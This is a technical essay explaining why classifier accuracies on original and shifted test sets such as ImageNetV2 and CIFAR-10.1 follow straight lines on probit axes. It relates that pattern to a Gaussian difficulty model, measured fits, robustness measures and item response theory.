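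For ImageNet, the predicted drop is largest for a model that falls from 56.9 to 43.1 percent, a loss of 13.9 points. AlexNet, which fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent, is almost exactly at this peak. For CIFAR-10, the largest predicted drop is 19 points, from a starting accuracy of 59.5 percent. All 34 models are far more accurate than that, in the range where the drop shrinks quickly as accuracy rises. The ImageNet networks are nearer their peak, where the curve is flat, so their drops vary much less.

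On ImageNet, the drop in accuracy from the original test set to ImageNetV2 does rise and then fall as original accuracy increases. The smallest Fisher vector model loses 6.2 points and the largest loses 11.0. AlexNet and two SqueezeNets, with original accuracies of 56 to 58 percent, lose 12.5 to 13.1 points. The ten networks with original accuracies between 69 and 72 percent lose 12.9 points on average, and the four best networks lose 10.3 to 10.7.

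The position of the peak is less certain because no model has an original accuracy between 58.2 and 69.0 percent. The largest drop, 13.6 points, is for a MobileNet with an original accuracy of 71.0 percent, and AlexNet loses 1.4 points less than the uniform shift predicts. These results suggest that the peak is somewhat above 57 percent, which would happen if the slope on probit axes were slightly below 1.

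### The ratio of new to original error

The two-population model multiplies every classifier's error by the same factor. Under a uniform shift, the factor is Φ(δ − x) / Φ(−x), which rises with accuracy.

The ratio of CIFAR-10.1 error to CIFAR-10 error rises from 1.92 for the weakest model to 2.81 for the best, close to the 1.88 and 3.00 that a uniform shift implies. If the best model had the weakest model's ratio, its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 would be 96.9 percent. Its actual accuracy was 95.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 94.5 to 96.4.

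A constant error ratio fits ImageNet even worse. PNASNet-large makes 1.63 times as many errors on the new images as on the originals. The smallest Fisher vector model is wrong on 78.8 percent of the original images, so the same ratio would give it an error rate of 128 percent on the new ones, but its actual ratio is 1.08.

Individual CIFAR-10 models scatter widely around the ratio predicted by the uniform shift. A network called DARC, at 96.6 percent accuracy, has a ratio of 3.1 instead of the predicted 2.6. A Shake-Shake network trained with Cutout, at 97.1 percent, has a ratio of 2.4 instead of 2.7. The original errors of these models are only about 3 percent, so small differences in accuracy change the ratio a lot.

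### Departures from a uniform shift

The results above depart most clearly from a uniform rise in difficulty at the bottom of the ImageNet accuracy range, where the gaps of the three Fisher vector models shrink from 0.32 to 0.30 to 0.24 as accuracy falls. The gap of the smallest of these models differs from that of PNASNet-large by more than five standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A line through those two models has a slope of 0.93 on probit axes, and the accuracy drop along it is largest at an original accuracy of about 65 percent.

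In the difficulty model, a slope of 0.93 means that difficulty is more widely spread in ImageNetV2 than in the original test set, with √(σ² + 1) about 8 percent larger. Lucky guesses are too rare to explain this slope, since random choice among 1,000 classes is right only 0.1 percent of the time. But the evidence for a wider spread is weak. The three Fisher vector models are versions of one design, and Recht and colleagues wrote their own code because they found no public reference version. Their implementation's top-5 accuracy was 17 percent below the published figures. AlexNet's gap is also smaller than PNASNet-large's, but by only a little over two standard errors if their sampling errors are treated as independent.

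A much larger departure appears when an answer counts as correct if any of five guesses is right. The images and models are the same, but the gaps are far from constant:

| Model | Top-5 accuracies (%) | Probit gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, smallest | 41.3 → 31.0 | 0.28 |
| AlexNet | 79.1 → 67.4 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 → 84.7 | 0.44 |
| PNASNet-large | 96.2 → 90.1 | 0.49 |

The line from the weakest to the best of these models has a slope of 0.89. The general difficulty model can fit this slope if difficulty has a wider spread in the new test set, but a uniform shift cannot. If PNASNet-large had the same gap as AlexNet, its new top-5 accuracy would be 92.1 percent, two points higher than it actually is. Whether a shift is uniform evidently depends on how answers are scored as well as on the images. An image with several plausible labels may be hard to get right in one guess and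 easy in five, so its difficulty can differ between top-1 and top-5 scoring.

The gap shows no clear pattern on CIFAR-10. It averages 0.49 for the 20 models at or above 95 percent accuracy and 0.46 for the other 14, which suggests a slope slightly below 1. But among the four random-features models, it grows from 0.45 to 0.50 as accuracy falls, which suggests a slope above 1.

The two easier versions of ImageNetV2 provide a further check, because they come from the same pool of Flickr images. Threshold0.7 contains images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and TopImages contains the ten images in each class with the highest selection frequencies.

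| Model | Gap on Threshold0.7 | Gap on TopImages |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
| AlexNet | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Fisher vectors, largest | 0.17 | 0.02 |

A negative gap means that the new images are easier. For the networks, each version is close to a uniform shift in difficulty, though the size of the shift differs between versions. Stricter selection makes the images easier, as expected. The largest Fisher vector model departs from the networks on both versions, this time by doing worse. A single wider or narrower spread can't explain all its results, and different images may be difficult for it.

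Miller and colleagues later tested 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.1 and 219 on ImageNetV2 and again found straight trends on probit axes, so the pattern does not depend on the models chosen in 2019. A uniform shift requires a slope of 1 as well as a straight trend. For top-1 accuracy, a slope of 1 is a good approximation on both datasets, with ImageNet's weakest models as the main exception.

### Reading "better models are more robust"

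A raw slope above 1 is poor evidence that more accurate models are more robust to a change of images, because it also appears when difficulty rises equally for every model. Recht and colleagues inferred from the raw slopes that robustness improves with accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model does lose fewer percentage points than the others, but its error nearly triples, while the weakest model's error does not quite double, so by that measure it is the less robust of the two. In probits, the two models lose about the same amount.

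From AlexNet to PNASNet-large, accuracy rises by 26.4 points on the original test set and 25.7 points on TopImages, a slope of 0.97. A uniform difficulty shift of −0.07 implies a slope of 0.96. The slope is probably below 1 because the images became easier and the best models had less to gain. Reading it the same way as the slopes for the harder test sets would instead imply that better models are slightly less robust.

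Later work separates the two questions by comparing each model with the trend. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines effective robustness as a model's accuracy on the shifted test set beyond what the trend predicts from its original accuracy. In the paper's example, one model falls from 80 to 75 percent and another from 90 to 76. The second is more accurate on the shifted set. If the trend were a uniform shift of 0.35, it would predict 68.9 percent for the first model and 82.4 percent for the second, so their effective robustness would be about +6 and −6 points.

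The baseline has to follow the curve for this to work across a wide range of accuracies. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) handles this by fitting the trend to logits. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP models, which are trained on images paired with text, lose about 6 points on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lose 12. At an original accuracy of 75 percent, those drops are 0.18 and 0.34 probits, a real difference in robustness. The original accuracy matters to this comparison because an ordinary network that reached 93 percent would also lose only 6 points under a uniform shift of 0.35 probits.

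A uniform rise in difficulty can also explain why a training method helps more on new images. In 2018, Recht and colleagues noted that Cutout, which hides a random patch of each training image, helped more on CIFAR-10.1 than on the original CIFAR-10 test set. It raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy from 95.9 to 97.0 percent on the original set and from 89.7 to 92.0 percent on the new one. A uniform shift would give a rise from 89.6 to 91.9 percent on the new set, which accounts for the larger gain. With a Shake-Shake network, Cutout added about 0.1 points on the original set and 1.6 on the new one, where a uniform shift would give about 0.3 at most. The excess may reflect a real gain in robustness, but it amounts to only about 26 of 2,000 images.

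The uniform shift also changes the test for overfitting. Recht and colleagues compared the slopes with 1, but if the new images are uniformly harder, the expected slope without overfitting is about 1.75 on CIFAR-10 and 1.15 on ImageNet. A slope of 1.3 on CIFAR-10 would then be a warning sign, even though it exceeds 1. A simpler test is whether the probit gap grows with accuracy, as it would if tuning had inflated the best models' scores most. On ImageNet, the average gap is 0.35 both for the ten best networks and for the ten with accuracies between 69 and 72 percent. On CIFAR-10, the gap is 0.03 larger for models at or above 95 percent than for the rest, but an inflation of 0.2 percentage points at 97 percent accuracy would account for that difference.

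## Why probit axes fit better than raw accuracy

A straight line on raw axes fails over a wide range of accuracies because both ends of the trend are fixed. On a 1,000-class test, a model that has learned nothing scores close to zero on both test sets, and a perfect model scores 100 percent on both. The only straight line between these points is the diagonal, which would mean that no model loses accuracy from one test set to the other.

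On raw accuracy axes, a line with a slope above 1 predicts accuracies below 0 or above 100 percent for some models. The ImageNet line of Recht and colleagues has a slope of 1.11 and reaches zero at an original accuracy of 18 percent. For the smallest Fisher vector model, which has an original accuracy of 21.2 percent, the line predicts a new accuracy of 3.3 percent, but the model scored 15.0 percent. For a model with perfect original accuracy, it predicts only 91 percent. A line with a slope below 1 can stay between 0 and 100 percent, but it can't pass through both (0, 0) and (100, 100).

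A trend that runs from corner to corner below the diagonal must start flatter than the diagonal and end steeper. The ImageNet results show this bend. The slope is 0.65 between the smallest and largest Fisher vector models, 0.93 from there to AlexNet, and 1.07 from AlexNet to PNASNet-large.

### One transform for each shape of distribution

The derivation of the probit line used normal distributions, but most of the argument works without them. If we call an image's difficulty plus the noise its threshold, then the accuracy of a model with skill s is the share of thresholds below s.

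Let F be any continuous, increasing cumulative distribution function. Suppose that the thresholds in both test sets follow F, except that each test set has its own position m and its own width k. A model of skill s then has the accuracies

A₁ = F((s − m₁) / k₁) on the original test set

A₂ = F((s − m₂) / k₂) on the shifted one.

Applying the inverse of F to both equations and eliminating s, as in the Gaussian case, gives

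F⁻¹(A₂) = (k₁/k₂) · F⁻¹(A₁) + (m₁ − m₂)/k₂.

If changing the test set only shifts or stretches the distribution of thresholds, applying the inverse of the distribution function F to the accuracies turns the trend into a straight line whose slope and offset depend only on the test sets. In the Gaussian difficulty model, F is Φ and each test set's scale k is √(σ² + 1).

The choice of F determines both the transform and what it means for every threshold to rise by the same amount.

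| Distribution of thresholds | Transform that straightens the trend | Effect of an equal rise in all thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None (raw accuracy) | Every model loses the same number of percentage points |
| Exponential | −ln(error) | Every model's error grows by the same factor |
| Logistic | Logit | Every model's ratio of accuracy to error shrinks by the same factor |
| Normal | Probit | Every model loses the same number of probits |

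The exponential row has the same constant error ratio as the model with easy and hard images. The uniform row gives a straight line on raw axes. If the thresholds of the original CIFAR-10 test set were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the published raw line would put those of CIFAR-10.1 between 0.43 and 1.02. CIFAR-10.1 would then have no images as easy as the easiest 43 percent of the original. That is hard to believe, because both sets of images came from the same source and were chosen under the same instructions. Bell-shaped distributions have tails, so a harder test set can still contain some very easy images.

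The normal distribution has one mathematical advantage, though it is only a matter of convenience. When difficulty rises uniformly, the thresholds shift and the line stays exact for any F. When the spread of difficulty changes but the noise does not, the line stays exact only if the sum of difficulty and noise keeps its shape. Normal difficulty plus normal noise is normal whatever the spreads, but logistic difficulty plus logistic noise is not logistic, so a change of spread would leave a logit trend slightly curved.

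The result also assumes that each model has a single skill. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, describe a thought experiment that breaks this assumption, in which a biased coin decides which of two models answers each image. Varying the bias traces a straight line between the two models on raw axes. An even mixture of PNASNet-large and the smallest Fisher vector model would score 52.1 percent on ImageNet and 43.6 percent on ImageNetV2. At 52.1 percent on ImageNet, the probit line through the two models gives 40.3 percent on ImageNetV2, so the mixture would sit 3.3 points above the line without any new ability. The mixture's chance of success is the average of two S-shaped curves in difficulty with different skills, so it does not follow a single such curve. The probit trend therefore describes the models people train, and a deliberately constructed classifier can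 depart from it.

A straight trend between just two test sets is weaker evidence than it looks, because some axis transform F will straighten almost any smooth, rising curve that runs below the diagonal from corner to corner. One can build F by choosing any spacing between one original accuracy and the corresponding new accuracy, then extending it step by step in both directions so that every model loses the same amount on the transformed axis. The evidence is stronger when a standard transform straightens the trend without being tailored to it, and stronger still when the same transform works for several shifted test sets compared with the same original.

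### The measured fits

Most comparisons of axes use R², the share of the variation in the models' new accuracies that a fitted line accounts for. An R² of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line.

Mania and Sra compared linear fits on raw and probit axes for 66 ImageNet models with original accuracies from 21 to 83 percent. Switching from raw to probit axes raises R² from 0.988 to 0.998, so the unexplained variance falls from 1.2 to 0.2 percent. The largest distance of any model from the fit falls from 4.4 percentage points to 1.

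Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, added logit axes to the comparison. To get a baseline for measuring effective robustness, they combined the published accuracies from the two studies by Recht and colleagues with those of several low-accuracy models from scikit-learn, a library of mostly classical methods. The logit fit best on both datasets, by 0.001 or 0.002, and they used it for the rest of their paper.

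| Source | Shifted test set | R², raw | R², probit | R², logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania and Sra | ImageNetV2 | 0.988 | 0.998 | – |
| Andreassen and colleagues | ImageNetV2 | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Andreassen and colleagues | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Miller and colleagues | ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These R² values are not strictly comparable across columns. R² measures variation in accuracy on raw axes but in probits on probit axes, which gives more weight to models near 0 or 100 percent. R² also rises when the models cover a wider range, even if their distances from the line stay the same. Measuring each model's distance from the line in percentage points avoids both problems.

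The next table makes that comparison for ImageNet models. Each of the three lines passes exactly through the smallest Fisher vector model, at 21.2 percent, and PNASNet-large, at 82.9 percent. The table shows what each line predicts for four models in between.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Actual new accuracy (%) | Raw line | Probit line | Logit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, largest | 35.1 | 24.1 | 27.9 | 25.8 | 25.3 |
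| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 47.7 | 44.4 | 43.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 64.1 | 62.2 | 61.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 66.7 | 66.4 |

The raw line is too high for all four models, by up to 3.8 points. The probit line is off by at most 1.7 points and the logit line by at most 1.2. The probit and logit lines differ by at most 1.1 points, which is about the margin of sampling error for a single model on 10,000 images.

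Probit axes fit better than raw axes almost entirely because of the weak models. Of the 67 ImageNet models, 61 have original accuracies between 69 and 83 percent. Over that range, a uniform shift of 0.35 probits produces a curve that dips only about 0.3 points below a straight line, too little to see. The evidence for a transform on ImageNet therefore comes from the other six models, which are AlexNet, two SqueezeNets and three Fisher vector models of a single design. Recht and colleagues left the Fisher vector models out of their main plots to make the differences between networks visible, and on those plots a straight line on raw axes looks adequate.

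Probit axes do not always fit better than raw ones. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compares the two for systems that answer questions about a passage of text. It uses SQuAD, a standard benchmark for this task, as the original test set, along with four new ones. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Switching from raw to probit axes clearly raises R² on two of the new test sets (from 0.91 to 0.94 and from 0.89 to 0.94), leaves it at 0.99 on one, and lowers it very slightly on the other (from 0.97 to 0.96). Because of the partial credit, F1 is not a share of correct answers, so the difficulty model does not strictly apply to it.

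Switching from raw to probit axes changes the slopes in that study more than the fits. The slopes range from 0.92 to 1.36 on raw axes and from 0.83 to 0.95 on probit axes. Three of the four raw slopes are above 1, which could suggest that better systems are more robust, but all four probit slopes are below 1. Under exact-match scoring, where an answer is either right or wrong, the raw slopes range from 0.92 to 1.18 and the probit slopes from 0.82 to 0.94.

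### The same axes for many shifts

Miller and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that the same transform works for many changes of test set. They trained models on one distribution, tested each on held-out data from that distribution and on data from a second, and plotted the two accuracies against each other on probit axes. Their study covered more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations, with models ranging from nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training images, to random forests and modern neural networks.

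| Original data | Shifted test set | What changes | Models | R² on probit axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | New images from the same source | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | A second such set, with other annotators | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Images from ImageNet, nine shared classes | 456 | 0.995 |
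| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | Altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | New images from the same source | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects | YCB-Objects, shifted | Rendering conditions of objects whose position a model must estimate | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW | FMoW, shifted | Later satellite images, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
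| iWildCam, pretrained models | iWildCam, shifted | Wildlife cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | iWildCam, shifted | Wildlife cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Six of these shifted test sets share CIFAR-10 as their original, so in the difficulty model they share the distribution of thresholds on the horizontal axis. If F were tailored to straighten the trend for CIFAR-10.1, there would be no particular reason to expect it to straighten the trend for fog too, yet the probit gives an R² of at least 0.99 on five of the six. Together, these fits are much better evidence for a common shape than any one of them alone.

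The CIFAR-10 models also cover the low and middle accuracy ranges, where there are few ImageNet models. Miller and colleagues varied the settings of three kinds of model with low, moderate and high accuracy, and trained them on subsets as small as 1,000 images. They also tested a network after each of its 350 passes through the training data. As the network learned, its accuracies moved up the same line that separate, fully trained models follow, with an R² above 0.99 for CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and fog.

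The table is limited as evidence. It lists only the shifts where the researchers saw a clear linear trend, and several others they tried showed a weak trend or none. Many of the models are variants of the same designs. The table also gives only the probit fits, so it can't show whether probit axes fit better than others. An appendix allows that comparison by plotting several pairs of test sets on raw, probit and logit axes. On ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2, R² is 0.98 on raw axes and rounds to 1.0 on both of the others. The improvement is most visible where accuracies span a wide range, as expected given that accuracy is bounded.

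### Probit or logit

The fits support an S-shaped relation between skill and accuracy, but they do not show that the curve is normal rather than logistic. In the middle of the range, the logit is nearly a constant multiple of the probit, and multiplying a whole axis by a constant keeps a straight line straight. The ratio of logit to probit rises from 1.6 at 55 percent accuracy to 1.7 at 85 percent and 1.9 at 98 percent, and only this change can distinguish the two curves.

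The results of Andreassen and colleagues don't settle whether logit or probit axes fit better. The logit fits slightly better, but they report no margin of error for the difference. Guessing may also affect their CIFAR-10 fit, which includes weak models, because both transforms assume that accuracy can fall to zero.

It would be easier to tell the probit from the logit with very accurate models. Extending the two ImageNet lines above to an original accuracy of 99 percent gives new accuracies of 96.9 percent for the probit and 97.7 percent for the logit. A test set of 10,000 images is large enough to detect that difference. But label errors can keep even an excellent model below 100 percent, so such a small difference would mean little unless we knew the highest accuracy the labels allow.

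Choosing probit or logit axes hardly affects how straight the line is, but it does affect how the slope is interpreted. Between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the five weakest models lose 0.47 probits on average and the five best lose 0.49, so the shift looks uniform. In logits, the same two groups lose 0.81 and 1.11. The logit line through the two averages has a slope of 0.86, close to the 0.83 that Andreassen and colleagues found with their larger set of models. If thresholds are normally distributed, CIFAR-10.1 is harder by about the same amount throughout, but if they are logistic, its thresholds are also spread about 17 percent more widely. The finding that CIFAR-10.1 is uniformly harder therefore depends on assuming a normal distribution, which the accuracies alone can't confirm.

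Recent work on language models tends to use the logistic curve for simplicity. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when the benchmark's tasks are closer together in difficulty. They reasoned that scores should rise roughly in proportion to capability until a benchmark becomes too easy or too hard, with smooth transitions at both ends. This is the general result with a logistic F. Taking the logit of the score gives α(C − D), so the scores of many models on any two benchmarks should fall on a line with slope α₂/α₁. The benchmarks here can cover quite different skills, and the fit is much looser than for copied test sets. Its average R² is 0.71 on benchmarks with more than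 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

*ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, fits a separate line for each model, with communication styles as the points. It places 24 styles on a common difficulty axis by averaging the logit pass rates of 16 models on each style. A slope of 1 means that the model's logit pass rate falls as much on harder styles as the average does. *ProactBench* adjusts the pass rates slightly before the transform because the logit of exactly 0 or 100 percent is infinite. Neither this work nor the formula of Ho and colleagues is evidence that the logit describes difficulty better than the probit.

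*Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) explains why the choice of S-shaped curve often matters little. In many statistical models, a wrong curve mainly rescales the estimates by an unknown constant and leaves their order intact. The paper's method estimates language models' abilities from both their answers and the length of their reasoning. In a simulation where it assumed the wrong curve, the method still ranked the models well, even against a standard method that assumed the correct logistic curve. Reasoning length provided extra information that contributed to this result, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of a wrong curve. It also tested only rankings, and a trend line needs correct distances as well.

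### A rival account from ordered models

Mania and Sra suggest that the good probit fit may be "a fortuitous consequence" of more general limits on how far models can stray from a raw line. Their argument starts from ordered models, for which a better model is right wherever a worse one is. Take three of these with original accuracies μ₁ < μ₂ < μ₃, and draw a straight line between the first and the third. The main term in their bound on the middle model's distance from that line is

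((δ₁ + δ₂)/2) · 2(μ₂ − μ₁)(μ₃ − μ₂)/(μ₃ − μ₁).

Here δ₁ and δ₂ limit the proportion by which each pattern of right and wrong answers can become rarer or more common in the new test set. The expression is zero when the middle model is as accurate as either of the others and largest when its accuracy is halfway between theirs. Models at the lower limit would trace a sagging curve much like the one a probit line makes on raw axes.

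For ImageNetV2, δ₁ = 0 and δ₂ = 0.25, with small constants added, cover 95 percent of the 274,560 patterns that Mania and Sra measured. With these values, their lower limits are close to the probit curve. Among the four models in the table of lines, AlexNet lies 3.7 points below the raw line between the two end models, and the main term of the limit gives 3.8. The corresponding figures are 2.2 and 1.9 for VGG-19, 0.9 and 1.1 for ResNet-152, and 3.8 and 2.7 for the largest Fisher vector model. The added constants contribute a little over a point to each limit.

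For the same reason, they tried a line with a single bend on raw accuracy axes. Its R² on the 66 models is 0.997, only 0.0004 below the probit line's before rounding. They expect bent lines to fit more generally than probit lines. But a bent line has more free parameters than a straight probit line, and they placed the bend at the sixth-weakest model, the lower edge of the main group of networks, so one piece covers a handful of old or small models and the other covers the remaining 60 or so. With so few models on the lower piece, almost any gentle curve would look like two straight segments.

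The bounds limit how far a model can be from the line but not in which direction, so they equally allow the middle models to lie above it. The difficulty model can explain why they lie below it. The middle of three ordered models falls below the line when images that only the best model gets right become more common relative to images that only the weakest gets wrong. A rise in difficulty has this effect because the share of images grows proportionally most at the hard end of the scale. This holds for both normal and logistic thresholds, so the explanation supports a shared rise in difficulty but not specifically the normal distribution.

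An easier test set should bend the trend the other way, with the middle models above the line. TopImages, the easiest version of ImageNetV2, is too similar to the original test set to test this, because they differ by only about 0.05 probits and the bend would be less than half a percentage point.

The bounds are also too loose to explain the fit on CIFAR-10. There δ₂ has to be 1.7 to cover the measured patterns, and Mania and Sra acknowledge that this gives a poor guarantee. Over the range from 83.3 to 98.4 percent, the bound would allow a model halfway between the ends to fall about 11 points from the raw-accuracy line, but the real models are far closer to it. Even on ImageNet, Mania and Sra set aside the middle one of the three Fisher vector models because its error patterns made the two test sets look far apart by their measure. That model still follows the common trend, so their conditions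 are sufficient for a nearly straight line but not necessary.

The two accounts are compatible, since a rise in difficulty is one way the frequencies of answer patterns can change within limits. The bounds are more general, but the difficulty model makes more specific predictions, including the direction of the curve, so it is easier to falsify.

### Normal inputs instead of normal difficulty

A probit line can also arise without any scale of difficulty. Miller and colleagues analysed an artificial task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each example is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ adds up the numbers, each multiplied by its weight, and chooses a class by the sign of the total. That total is itself normally distributed, so the classifier's accuracy is

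A = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)),

where θ·μ measures how well the weights line up with the difference between the classes and ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. The probit appears here because the inputs are normal.

The shift multiplies the class mean by α and the standard deviation by γ, and adds a push of size β in a random direction. Without the push, the shift would multiply the probit of every classifier's accuracy by α/γ. The push adds a different amount for each classifier, but in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed set of weights. The push's effect therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, provided that the classifier was trained without knowledge of the push. In a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, linear classifiers followed the predicted line closely, as did some nonlinear ones, which the proof does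 not cover.

In the difficulty model, the slope compares the spread of thresholds in the two test sets, while in the Gaussian data model it measures how much harder the classes have become to tell apart relative to the noise. The data model's line has no offset, so it passes through the point where both accuracies are 50 percent, and the best classifiers lose the most probits when the task gets harder. If the slope α/γ is 0.7, a classifier at 2 probits loses 0.6 and one at 0.5 loses 0.15.

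The CIFAR-10 models do not behave like this. No single factor fits both the best model, which needs 0.79, and the weakest, which needs 0.48, whereas subtracting about half a probit from each nearly reproduces both results. Miller and colleagues did not intend their two-class example to describe real images, so this mismatch does not refute its main idea. But a theory based on normally distributed inputs would need another source for the offset, which the difficulty model attributes to harder images.

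## The same model in item response theory

Psychologists used models of this kind for school exams decades before Recht and colleagues proposed one for ImageNet. Item response theory, the branch of psychological testing that developed them, gives each person an ability and each question (or "item") a difficulty, both on the same scale. Examiners can't observe either directly. They see only a table with a row for each person, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer.

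Each question has an item characteristic curve, which gives the chance of a right answer at every level of ability. The curve is low for people far below the question's difficulty, rises most steeply near it, and levels off above it. Harder questions have curves further to the right. If classifiers replace people and images replace questions, ability is what earlier sections called skill.

### From the normal ogive to the logistic curve

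The earliest of these curves was the cumulative normal distribution Φ, which statisticians also call the normal ogive. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone used it to model how people compare two things, such as weights, assuming that they perceive each with normally distributed noise. Ledyard Tucker, who introduced the term "item characteristic curve" in 1946, used the normal ogive for exam questions, and Frederic Lord developed the theory more fully in the early 1950s.

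de Ayala, in *The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory* (2022), derives the curve from a hidden tendency to answer a question correctly. The tendency depends partly on ability and partly on a normally distributed error specific to that question. The person answers correctly if the tendency reaches a threshold h. Suppose that ability θ and the tendency both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is r. The tendency is then rθ plus an error with variance 1 − r², so the chance of a right answer is

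P = Φ( (rθ − h) / √(1 − r²) ) = Φ( a(θ − b) ),

where a = r / √(1 − r²) and b = h / r. Here b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A correlation of 0.71 gives a discrimination of 1, and a correlation of 0.45 gives about 0.5. If every question has the same discrimination, one can choose the unit of the scale to make it 1. That leaves the one-parameter normal-ogive model, P = Φ(θ − b).

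The normal curve has no simple formula, which made it slow to work with on early computers. In reports from 1957 and 1958, Allan Birnbaum replaced it with the logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), the inverse of the logit. (The σ with brackets is this function; the σ without them is still the difficulty spread.) In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest logistic version from a different starting point. He wanted comparisons between people that did not depend on which questions they had answered. The Rasch model, also known as the one-parameter logistic model, is

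P = σ(θ − b).

The odds of a right answer are then e^(θ − b). Dividing one person's odds by another's on the same question cancels b, so a person one unit more able has about 2.7 times the odds of success on every question.

The two-parameter logistic model restores discrimination:

P = σ( a(θ − b) ).

The three-parameter model, also Birnbaum's, adds a guessing floor c for multiple-choice tests, where even someone who knows nothing is sometimes right:

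P = c + (1 − c) · σ( a(θ − b) ).

With four equally plausible options, c would be about 0.25. The next table gives the percentage chance of a right answer under four versions of the model.

| Ability minus difficulty | Normal ogive, a = 1 | Logistic, a = 1.7 | Logistic, a = 0.85 | Logistic, a = 1.7, c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 15.4 | 27.4 |
| −1 | 15.9 | 15.4 | 29.9 | 36.6 |
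| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 70.1 | 88.4 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 96.8 | 84.6 | 97.6 |

All three logistic models are in common use. According to *Item Response Models in Psychometrika and Psychometric Textbooks*, the journal *Psychometrika* published 377 articles relevant to item response theory between 1936 and 2018. The Rasch model appears in 107 of them, the three-parameter model in 85 and the two-parameter model in 64.

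### Why a factor of 1.7 makes the curves agree

The first two columns of percentages hardly differ because the logistic curve, once rescaled, has nearly the same shape as the normal one. At the midpoint, the normal curve has a slope of 0.399 and the logistic curve has a slope of a/4, where a is the scaling factor, so matching the slopes gives a = 1.60. Matching the standard deviations of the two distributions instead gives a = 1.81. A value in between, about 1.7, keeps the curves within 1 percentage point of each other everywhere.

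In *β³-IRT*, Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019) note that the normal and logistic versions behave very similarly in practice and that researchers often choose between them for mathematical convenience. In the tails, however, the two curves differ more in relative terms. Three units above a question's difficulty, the chance of a wrong answer is 0.13 percent under the normal curve and 0.61 percent under the logistic one. Very accurate classifiers operate in this range, which is why probit and logit axes can give different slopes for CIFAR-10.

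The choice of curve also affects how much information accuracy carries about ability. Under the Rasch model, once the questions' difficulties are known, the number a person got right contains everything the table can reveal about their ability, so it doesn't matter which ones they were. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, proves this. Among models in which success depends only on ability minus difficulty, only the logistic curve has this property.

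The normal ogive gives more weight to surprising answers. If a person misses a question two units below their ability, the difference between that answer and its expected value gets about 1.5 times the weight it would get under the rescaled logistic curve, which weights all questions equally. Accuracy is therefore a slightly incomplete summary of skill in the Gaussian difficulty model, even if all the model's assumptions hold.

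### The correspondence, term by term

The Gaussian difficulty model of 2019 is a one-parameter normal-ogive model averaged over normally distributed items.

| Gaussian difficulty model | Item response theory |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Person |
| Image | Item |
| Skill s | Ability θ |
| Difficulty τ | Difficulty b |
| Chance of a correct answer, Φ(s − τ) | Item characteristic curve of the one-parameter normal-ogive model |
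| Noise with standard deviation 1 for every image | Discrimination a = 1 for every item |
| Accuracy can fall to zero | Guessing floor c = 0 |
| Difficulties with mean μ and spread σ | Distribution of item difficulties in the exam |
| Accuracy on the whole test set | Test characteristic curve |

The test characteristic curve is the average of the curves of all the questions in an exam. It gives the share of questions that a person of a given ability should get right. For n questions with difficulties b₁ to bₙ, it is

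T(θ) = (1/n) · [Φ(θ − b₁) + … + Φ(θ − bₙ)].

When there are many questions and their difficulties follow a normal distribution, this average becomes Φ((θ − μ) / √(σ² + 1)), the accuracy formula derived earlier. This is also a normal ogive, with difficulty μ and discrimination 1/√(σ² + 1). An exam whose questions differ more in difficulty has a flatter curve, even though the curves for the individual questions are just as steep. When σ = 1.73, the exam's curve is half as steep as each question's.

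The slope of the trend line is then the discrimination of the shifted test set divided by that of the original. Under a uniform shift, the two test characteristic curves have the same shape, and one lies further to the right.

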